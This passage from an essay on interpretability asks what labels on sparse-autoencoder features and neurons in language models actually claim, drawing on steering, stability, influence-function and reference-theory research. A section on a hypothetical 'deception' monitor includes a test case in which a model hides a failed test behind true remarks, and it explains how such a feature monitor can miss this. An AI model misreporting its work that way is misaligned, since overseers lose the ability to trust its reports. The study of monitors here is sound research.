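Their main calculation uses the last step of a language model, which multiplies the final activation vector by an output vector for each possible next token to get that token's score. Multiplying a feature's direction by the same output vectors gives the feature's direct effect on each score. Suppose a water feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the output vector for "lake" is (0.6, 0.5, 0). The product is 0.36 + 0.40, or 0.76, so with a coefficient of 5 the feature raises the score of "lake" by 3.8. If the vector for "judge" is (0, −0.7, 0.6),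 the product is −0.56 and the feature lowers that score by 2.8. This leaves out a rescaling step and anything that later layers do. A similar calculation with the vectors for input tokens estimates which tokens activate the feature.

Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it promoted most had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promoted "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", while another promoted "Ex", "ex" and "EX". In two Gemma models, about a quarter of the features in a layer passed all three tests on average. This proportion depends partly on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples. Features for words also pass the spelling test more easily than features for things, since "water", "Water" and "waters" are spelled much more alike than "rain", "lake" and "tap".

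In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers passed the test on output tokens, but over half of those in the last layer did. The test on input tokens gave the opposite pattern. A researcher who looks only at outputs would conclude that the early features mean nothing, even though many of them activate on particular tokens.

To check that the calculated effects were real, Liu and Deng set features to zero on the passages where those features were most active. This changed the score of the token each semantic feature promoted most by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a comparable feature that had failed the tests changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. This is good evidence for the use claim, at least for effects on the next word. But a feature for the liquid and a feature for the word "water" could both promote "water", so this kind of effect doesn't show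 whether a feature refers to the liquid or the word.

### Steering

The best-known demonstration of a feature's effects used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. After finding it in 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude with the feature set to an artificially high level. Changing a model's behaviour in this way is called steering. It tests the use claim more directly than a list of promoted words does, because the researcher can see what the model writes.

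Later results, several of which Hoang and colleagues cite, were less clear-cut. In 2024 Durmus and colleagues found that steering could have effects one would not predict from the feature's inputs. Other researchers found that the effect of steering varied from prompt to prompt and was sometimes the opposite of what they intended. In 2025 Wu and colleagues reported that simpler methods often steered models better than autoencoder features did. The same year, Arad and colleagues offered a partial explanation by distinguishing features that mainly capture patterns in the input from features with an understandable effect on the output. A label that describes a feature's inputs well may therefore be a poor guide to steering.

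Hoang and colleagues tested whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts. Using Gemma 2 2B and three kinds of autoencoder, they removed a feature in many different passages and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed each time. If the feature always pushed the output in the same direction, these changes would lie along a line, but this was rare.

Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of features. *Value-like* features carry stable information, such as which country a city is in. *Pointer-like* features help with an operation on whatever the passage supplies. To find pointer-like features, they gave the model tasks such as copying the word that had followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt, or applying a rule about invented categories. Between 4 and 78 features qualified for each of these tasks, compared with thousands for the task about cities.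 The effects of value-like features often had some structure, though they usually spread over several directions, while the effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

The scatter makes sense for a feature that helps with copying. Removing it might lower the score of "water" in one passage and of "enlarged" in another, depending on the word to be copied. The feature works more like a pronoun than a name. It may not refer to anything, and if it does, its referent changes with the passage. A label such as "copying" then describes what the feature does, and it is a mistake to read the label as the name of a referent. The value-like features are better candidates for having a fixed referent, but even adjusting one of those doesn't simply strengthen or weaken a single concept.

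### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

All these methods assume that there is a definite feature to label. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders shared just 30% of their features.

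Lim and colleagues ran a similar test on a much smaller model, Pythia 70M. They counted a feature as stable if two other autoencoders each had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 64% of features were stable when each autoencoder could use up to 64 features at once, but only about 3% were stable when the limit was 256. The matched features seemed to be the same, since they were active on much the same tokens. All the autoencoders received the data in the same order, which probably made matches more likely.

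Label scores don't reveal this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. One type of autoencoder strictly matched only 2% of the reference features when trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% when trained on 50 million. Yet the usual labelling procedure often gave higher scores to the autoencoders trained on less data. Two researchers could therefore disagree about which features a network has, even though their labels predict activations equally well.

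This is a problem for a historical theory. Changing an autoencoder's starting weights doesn't alter the network's own training, or its connection through texts to rivers and lakes. If a water feature appears with one set of starting weights and not with another, the network's history can't fully explain why the feature exists. The problem may be less serious if Ghosh and colleagues' summary of a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues is right. It reports that unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in small regions of activation space that do recur. Different autoencoders may be finding different directions in the same region, so the whole region might refer to something even if no single direction in it does.

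Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), they prove that if a model's vectors are sums of a few features from a fixed list, then under certain assumptions no other list describes them as efficiently. Their informal example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until they want to mention a tree in a forest and have to add a word like "nosidewalk". A single feature for French texts about water has the same drawback, because the model also has to represent French texts about law.

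The theory predicts that larger autoencoders should keep many of the features that smaller ones find. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different kinds of data shared between 26% and 59% of their features. These results support the idea that some features belong to the model and not just to the autoencoder, but a feature that doesn't recur may be an artefact even if its label looks good.

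### Good labels for random directions

More troublingly, labels might score well even if the autoencoder had learned very little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data, so they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. They made each vector of 100 numbers by adding up about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the vectors but found almost none of the directions. One found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type found nearly all of them when every direction was equally common. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth found 43% and the other three found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

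Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models and built three baselines in which part of the autoencoder kept its random starting values. In one, each feature's direction was random. In another, the weights that determine when a feature is active were random, and training could set only the threshold and the direction. In the third, directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. The baselines did nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders:

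| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of the automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a given concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are not completely random, since each learned something. The third let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to add a substantial component in any direction. The comparison therefore shows that a high score is weak evidence that training has found the network's own features, but not that trained features are meaningless.

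In the baseline with random activation weights, even an arbitrary direction may be most active on passages with a common theme, because passages about similar things tend to produce similar activations. Suppose one such direction gets the label "water" and the label predicts its activity well. The correlation claim is then true. But the direction was chosen at random, and the network's training did not select it to track water. On a historical theory, the label's accuracy would give us no reason to say that this direction refers to water.

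Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to use a statistical test to separate real features from chance ones. The test compared each of 512 highly active features in Pythia 70M with an artificial decoy that had the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Only 129 features outperformed their decoys by a large enough margin. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. This goes too far, because a feature for legal language may be real and still not help classify film reviews. The test does support the information claim for features labeled "positive sentiment".

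### Back to single neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons had seemed hard to understand. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped describe the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on single neurons too soon. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on design problems in early networks and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata improved the design without changing the network's size or training data.

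Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. These estimates depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Deciding whether this is one job or several is much like deciding whether the neuron refers to a ship, to sea travel or to the technology of the period, so the 90% estimate can't be used to determine what any neuron refers to.

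Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Random text contains few near misses, so this result has the same weakness as the test of "water" on passages about law and football. Their other tests were more demanding. In one, they replaced a neuron's activity with what the judge predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. This also tests the use claim, because the rest of the network has to be able to work with the prediction. In another, they used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

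Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they tested raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models. The proportion of neurons needed for each token fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have individually readable neurons and still require far more labels to account for a single token.

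Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They used a readout called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change inside the model affects later activity, averaged over many positions in texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) point out in *Circuits Updates* that some of those positions add a lot of noise, so the readout is an approximation. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

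Neurons suit a historical theory better than autoencoder features do. Training adjusts a neuron's weights directly, and the neuron exists whether or not anyone trains a second network. Cammarata followed neurons during training and saw many that first responded to one kind of input come to respond to related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", where those letters never occur together. If the first examples fix a referent, as a baptism does, this neuron refers to a pair of letters. If the dominant source fixes it, as Evans thought, the neuron may now refer to home improvement. A researcher who labeled the finished neuron by its inputs, weights or effects could not tell that it began by detecting two letters.

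## What should a feature label claim?

The neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" could end up with several labels. A researcher might write "active on texts about home improvement", "makes the names of tools more likely" or just "home improvement". The first describes the neuron's inputs and the second its effects. The short label could mean either of these, or it could mean that the neuron stands for home improvement. For the water feature, the three policies would lead to different claims:

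| Policy | Full wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe inputs | "Active mainly on passages about water" | Many activating passages on other subjects |
| Describe effects | "Makes words about water more likely" | No such change when researchers adjust the feature |
| Name a referent | "Stands for water" | Evidence that it stands for clear liquids, the word "water" or nothing |

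### Inputs and effects

The most modest policy is to describe the inputs that activate the feature. Researchers can check the description on new passages, and it can be true whichever theory of reference is right. Since the description depends on the texts used, a careful label would name the text collection.

This is a problem because people use input labels to decide which features to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of predicting what happens when researchers switch off a single feature. One used a formula fitted to how the feature's activity varies with the model's behaviour. The other used the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Among features that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases and the formula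 in 17–35%, which is worse than chance.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found a similar mismatch between labels and behaviour. They fitted a formula to predict, from the activity of 75 labelled features, whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. Almost all the features with the largest weights predicted compliance, even though they were mostly active on harmful content. The formula was right for 69.6% of a mixed set of requests, barely better than the 68.0% from always guessing the more common answer. Because it was fitted to activity, it also has the weakness that Guo and colleagues identified and can't show that these features *cause* compliance. The result does show that it is unsafe to guess a feature's effect from a label for its inputs.

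Anyone who wants to steer a model is therefore better off with a label for effects. Such a label has to include the context in which researchers measured the effect, since the same feature can do different things in different passages. It also gives no standard of correctness. If the water feature makes "water" more likely in a passage about varnish, the label is still true, and we can call this a mistake only if we also say what the feature is supposed to do or what it stands for.

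### Why name a referent at all?

Cappelen and Dever have a practical reason for wanting the parts of a network to have content. In their story, the bank shows Lucie a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit with the output 13,483, and she asks what that number means about her. The bank replies that no single point in the network means anything. They argue in their last chapter that, if so, the bank can't justify its verdict, because a justification consists of reasons and reasons have content.

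Suppose the neuron had the label "late payments". If the label describes the neuron's inputs, the bank can tell Lucie that a neuron usually active on records with late payments was active on hers. If the label also describes the neuron's effects, the bank can add that the neuron lowered her score. For the bank to say that the network counted her late payments against her, the neuron must stand for late payments. Lucie can then answer that she has never paid late and that the network is wrong.

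Cappelen and Dever nevertheless think that studying a network's internal computations is the wrong way to make AI explainable. They argue that content depends on external factors and that people have always explained their decisions without knowing anything about their own neurons. They conclude that knowledge of the internal structure is unnecessary, and they are tempted to conclude that it is also irrelevant.

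That last step goes too far. People can usually say what their reasons were, but SmartCredit only outputs a number. A chatbot can offer a reason, but someone still has to check whether that reason played any part in producing the answer, and looking inside the model is one way to do that. Externalism also gives researchers a reason to look inside, because if history gives a particular internal state its content, they have to identify the state before they can trace its history.

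Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for networks should separate content from mere correlation, explain error, identify which internal states carry the content, and help predict the results of changing those states. A label that names a referent should meet the same standard. If "stands for water" explains no errors and predicts nothing beyond what a label describing the feature's inputs would, the researcher has no reason to make the stronger claim.

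The stronger claim also needs more evidence. Activations and weights aren't enough, since the twin models on Earth and Twin Earth have the same weights. A researcher would have to know which training data shaped the feature and what training rewarded it for, and would have to test it on cases where one candidate referent is present and the other is absent.

### Tracing a feature to its training data

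Suppose we want to know how much one training passage contributed to the water feature's activity on a sentence about rain. The direct method is to remove the passage, train the network again and compare. Since nobody can afford to do this for every passage, researchers estimate the result with influence functions, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as a classical method from statistics. The estimate for removing a passage *z* is

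change in φ ≈ (1/*n*) ∇φ · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

Here φ is the feature's activity on the sentence, which we want to explain, and *n* is the number of training examples. ∇*L*(*z*) is the slope of the error on the passage with respect to each weight, so it measures how the passage was pushing the weights during training. *H* is the curvature of the average error, which measures how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Together they give the shift in the weights when the passage is removed from training. ∇φ converts that shift into a change in the feature's activity.

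A model with one weight *w* shows how this works. We train it on 100 numbers, ninety-nine 1s and one 11, with the error (*w* − *x*)²/2 for each number *x*. Training sets *w* to the average, 1.10. The slope of the error for the 11 is 1.10 − 11, or −9.9, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 11 will change *w* by −9.9/100, or −0.099. Retraining without it gives *w* = 1, a change of −0.10.

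The formula is harder to apply to large networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which it rarely does. For a billion weights, *H* would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add in *Under the Influence* that the effect of removing one example varies with chance events in training, and that the method can miss the combined effect of a group of examples. A causal theory of reference needs to account for such combined effects. If a thousand passages describe rain in much the same words, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although the feature might not exist if all of them were removed.

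### Results for single parts of a network

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses φ to measure how one part of a network behaves, and counts only the weights of that part. Chen and colleagues tested this on small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. Their main targets were induction heads, components that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. These heads formed later when the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, were removed, and sooner when those examples were duplicated. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. But the heads eventually became about equally strong either way, so no small set of examples was indispensable.

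This is good evidence about causes, but it is harder to use as evidence about reference. The most influential texts included computer code, mathematical markup and meaningless repeated letters. One was a file of colour settings, which mattered because it was repetitive; an induction head has nothing to do with colour. Attribution can identify an example without identifying which aspect of it shaped the feature, so the qua problem returns.

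Chen and colleagues also applied the method to two autoencoder features. The top training examples for a feature active on mathematical notation contained such notation, and those for a feature connected with line breaks contained many line breaks. The researchers present these as preliminary examples and did not retrain a model to check them. Both features concern the form of a text, so they can't show whether the method would help with a feature for something outside the text.

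The evidence is stronger for fine-tuning. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) let φ be the activity of a chosen direction, such as one associated with an "evil" persona. They fine-tuned a model on data that was half harmless and half things like bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by their influence on φ, removed some and trained again. Across their datasets, this ranking gave better control over how "evil" the model's answers were than ordinary influence functions did. With insecure code, training on a small, highly ranked subset raised the "evil" score from about 1% to roughly 10%.

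The choice of φ affected which training data the researchers found. In one answer, the fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to data about legal terms and tax relief, while the method aimed at the "evil" direction traced it to data about oppression, conspiracies and crime. The experiment shows which examples strengthen the behaviour. But the researchers chose that direction because they already associated it with evil, so the experiment doesn't test whether "evil" is the right name for it.

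### Influence and subject matter

An influential example need not be about the thing a feature stands for. To test the connection, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one language model on a collection of text and another on the same collection without sentences that had a certain property. The properties they tested included the use of words like "himself" and facts such as which city is the capital of Poland. If only the first model learned the property, a good method for finding influential examples should trace it to the sentences the second model never saw. On average the influential sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property. They also cite a study by Ruis and colleagues (2025) in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

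This doesn't necessarily mean that the method has failed. In 2024 Misra and Mahowald trained a model on text from which they had removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days", and the model still learned the construction from related ones. Passages about oil or sand could likewise help shape a water feature. A causal theorist would then have to explain why the feature doesn't also refer to oil or sand.

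Results also depend on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve ways of ranking training documents, some based on gradients and others on internal activity or shared words. Different types of methods agreed little on the full rankings, and the level of agreement varied with the task. A claim that certain texts shaped a feature should therefore name the method used to identify them.

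Retraining is the best check. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. Removing the ten most influential examples for each entity and retraining made the model repeat the falsehoods less often. The same kind of experiment could help to show what training rewarded. Researchers could train one small model on ordinary text and another on text without any passages about clear liquids other than water, such as vodka. If the first model's water feature doesn't respond to vodka but the second model's does, then training probably rewarded the first model partly for telling water from other clear liquids, which would favour the label "water" over "clear liquid". Such checks take a lot of computing time, though. Those in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

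Even perfect attribution would leave a choice to make, because influence scores alone can't separate mistaken examples from proper samples.

### Labels as glosses

Perhaps researchers should stop looking for the one correct label. On Egan's view, a label is a gloss chosen to suit its audience. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* also holds that the best explanation depends on the interpreter, because people understand things through concepts they already have and want explanations for different purposes. A rough label may be enough for steering a chatbot's style but not for guaranteeing the behaviour of a safety-critical system. Williams and colleagues similarly deny that a network has a single correct division into parts.

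This seems right about which description to give, but purposes are a worse guide to whether the description is true. A tourist and an engineer need different maps of a city, but a bridge in the wrong place is an error on both. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts a similar limit on the role of purposes, since it requires an explanation to match the network's activity at each stage as well as its output.

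On the pragmatic view, the purpose helps to select the label, so the label should state that purpose. Otherwise someone may reuse a label written for browsing stories as a safety alarm.

### A record for a "deception" feature

Suppose that researchers find a feature while studying fiction about liars and label it "deception". Later, another team fine-tunes the model to answer customers' questions and uses the feature to watch for dishonest answers. A fuller record, with invented findings, might look like this:

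| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | One direction in a middle layer of the original model, from a named autoencoder |
| Activating inputs | Mostly stories in which a character lies; some warnings about fraud |
| Effects | In stories, switching it off makes "lied" and "pretended" less likely |
| Training sources | Detective novels and advice on bluffing at cards, according to influence functions applied to a sample of the data; no retraining |
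| After fine-tuning | More often active than before; nobody has measured its effects again or traced the change to particular examples |
| Unknown | Whether it is active when the model misleads a user; what training rewarded it for; whether another autoencoder would find it |
| Wording supported | "Active on stories about lying; promotes words for lying in the original model" |
| Wording not supported | "The model is deceiving the user" |

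The feature could refer to real deception even though it originated in fiction, just as children who learn the word "pirate" from stories can use it for real pirates. But it could refer to deception without indicating that any is taking place. A feature for water, for example, can be active on the sentence "The Moon has no water." The monitoring team needs the stronger claim that the feature's activity indicates actual deception.

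Williams and colleagues supply distinctions that help to design a test. On a standard definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief, and lying means stating something one doesn't believe. People can deceive by saying only true things, and they can say false things in jokes, in role play or by mistake. The table shows when the feature should be active if it responds to each of four candidates:

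| Test case | Deceit as a topic | A false statement | Somebody misleading somebody | The model misleading its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A character in a novel lies to a detective | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |
| An accurate essay asks why people lie | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| A historian gets a date wrong | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The model hides a failed test behind true remarks | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Active |

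We can't tell the first three candidates apart using the novels that led to the label. The last test case matters most to the monitoring team, because a feature for deceit as a topic wouldn't activate when the model was misleading someone. It would also cause a false alarm whenever a customer asked for a story about a swindler.

The fourth candidate is also difficult because philosophers disagree about whether current models have intentions. The team could avoid the question by testing whether the feature predicts answers that leave users with false beliefs, and wording the label accordingly. Related work gives reason for caution. Williams and colleagues report that when Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true, they found that the probes had often learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training set.

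A correct label also wouldn't be enough to decide what to do about the feature. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another keeps home addresses private, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Developers who removed everything labelled "deception" might remove all three.

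The team could fill one gap fairly quickly. Fine-tuning sets are small, and Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in about 20 minutes, not counting the time to calculate the inverse curvature. Their method could suggest which examples made this feature more active. If these were polite evasions in customer service, the team would have a reason to test the feature on evasive answers.

### Features that fit no human concept

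A fuller record doesn't help if no human word fits the feature. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts a network relies on but people cannot understand, even with good explanations. It argues that interpretability depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, but leaves this as a conjecture. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility of alien content even in models trained on human text, because training may favour distinctions that help with prediction but that people have never needed.

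An odd set of inputs isn't enough to establish that a feature has alien content. Habibi and colleagues describe a feature that was active on requests for conspiracy theories among harmful prompts, and on requests for e-mail subject lines among harmless ones. The autoencoder may have merged two unrelated things, or the model may treat both as one kind of task, perhaps writing a short, eye-catching claim. Researchers could change the feature in both settings to see whether the effects are similar, which would favour a single category, or unrelated, which would suggest a mixture.

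If the category is real, a familiar word for it is convenient but risky. A reader who sees the label "conspiracy theories" will expect the feature to be active on a historian's account of a conspiracy theory, but not on an e-mail about a meeting. If a human word fits with a few exceptions, the label can list them, as in "water, and also vodka, but not ice". Labeling the feature with a number and some examples would mislead less when the exceptions outnumber the cases that fit.

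Researchers could also invent a word. Cappelen and Dever use "S" for the property that makes their stop-sign network blink. They point out that human languages may have had no expression for this property before, but now there is one. They can refer to S without grasping it, as Putnam could refer to elms without recognising one. But Putnam could rely on experts who knew elms, and nobody is an expert on S. If "S" means whatever makes the network blink, the network can never be wrong about S. To allow for mistakes, researchers would need another way to identify the category, such as by what the training examples that shaped the feature have in common.
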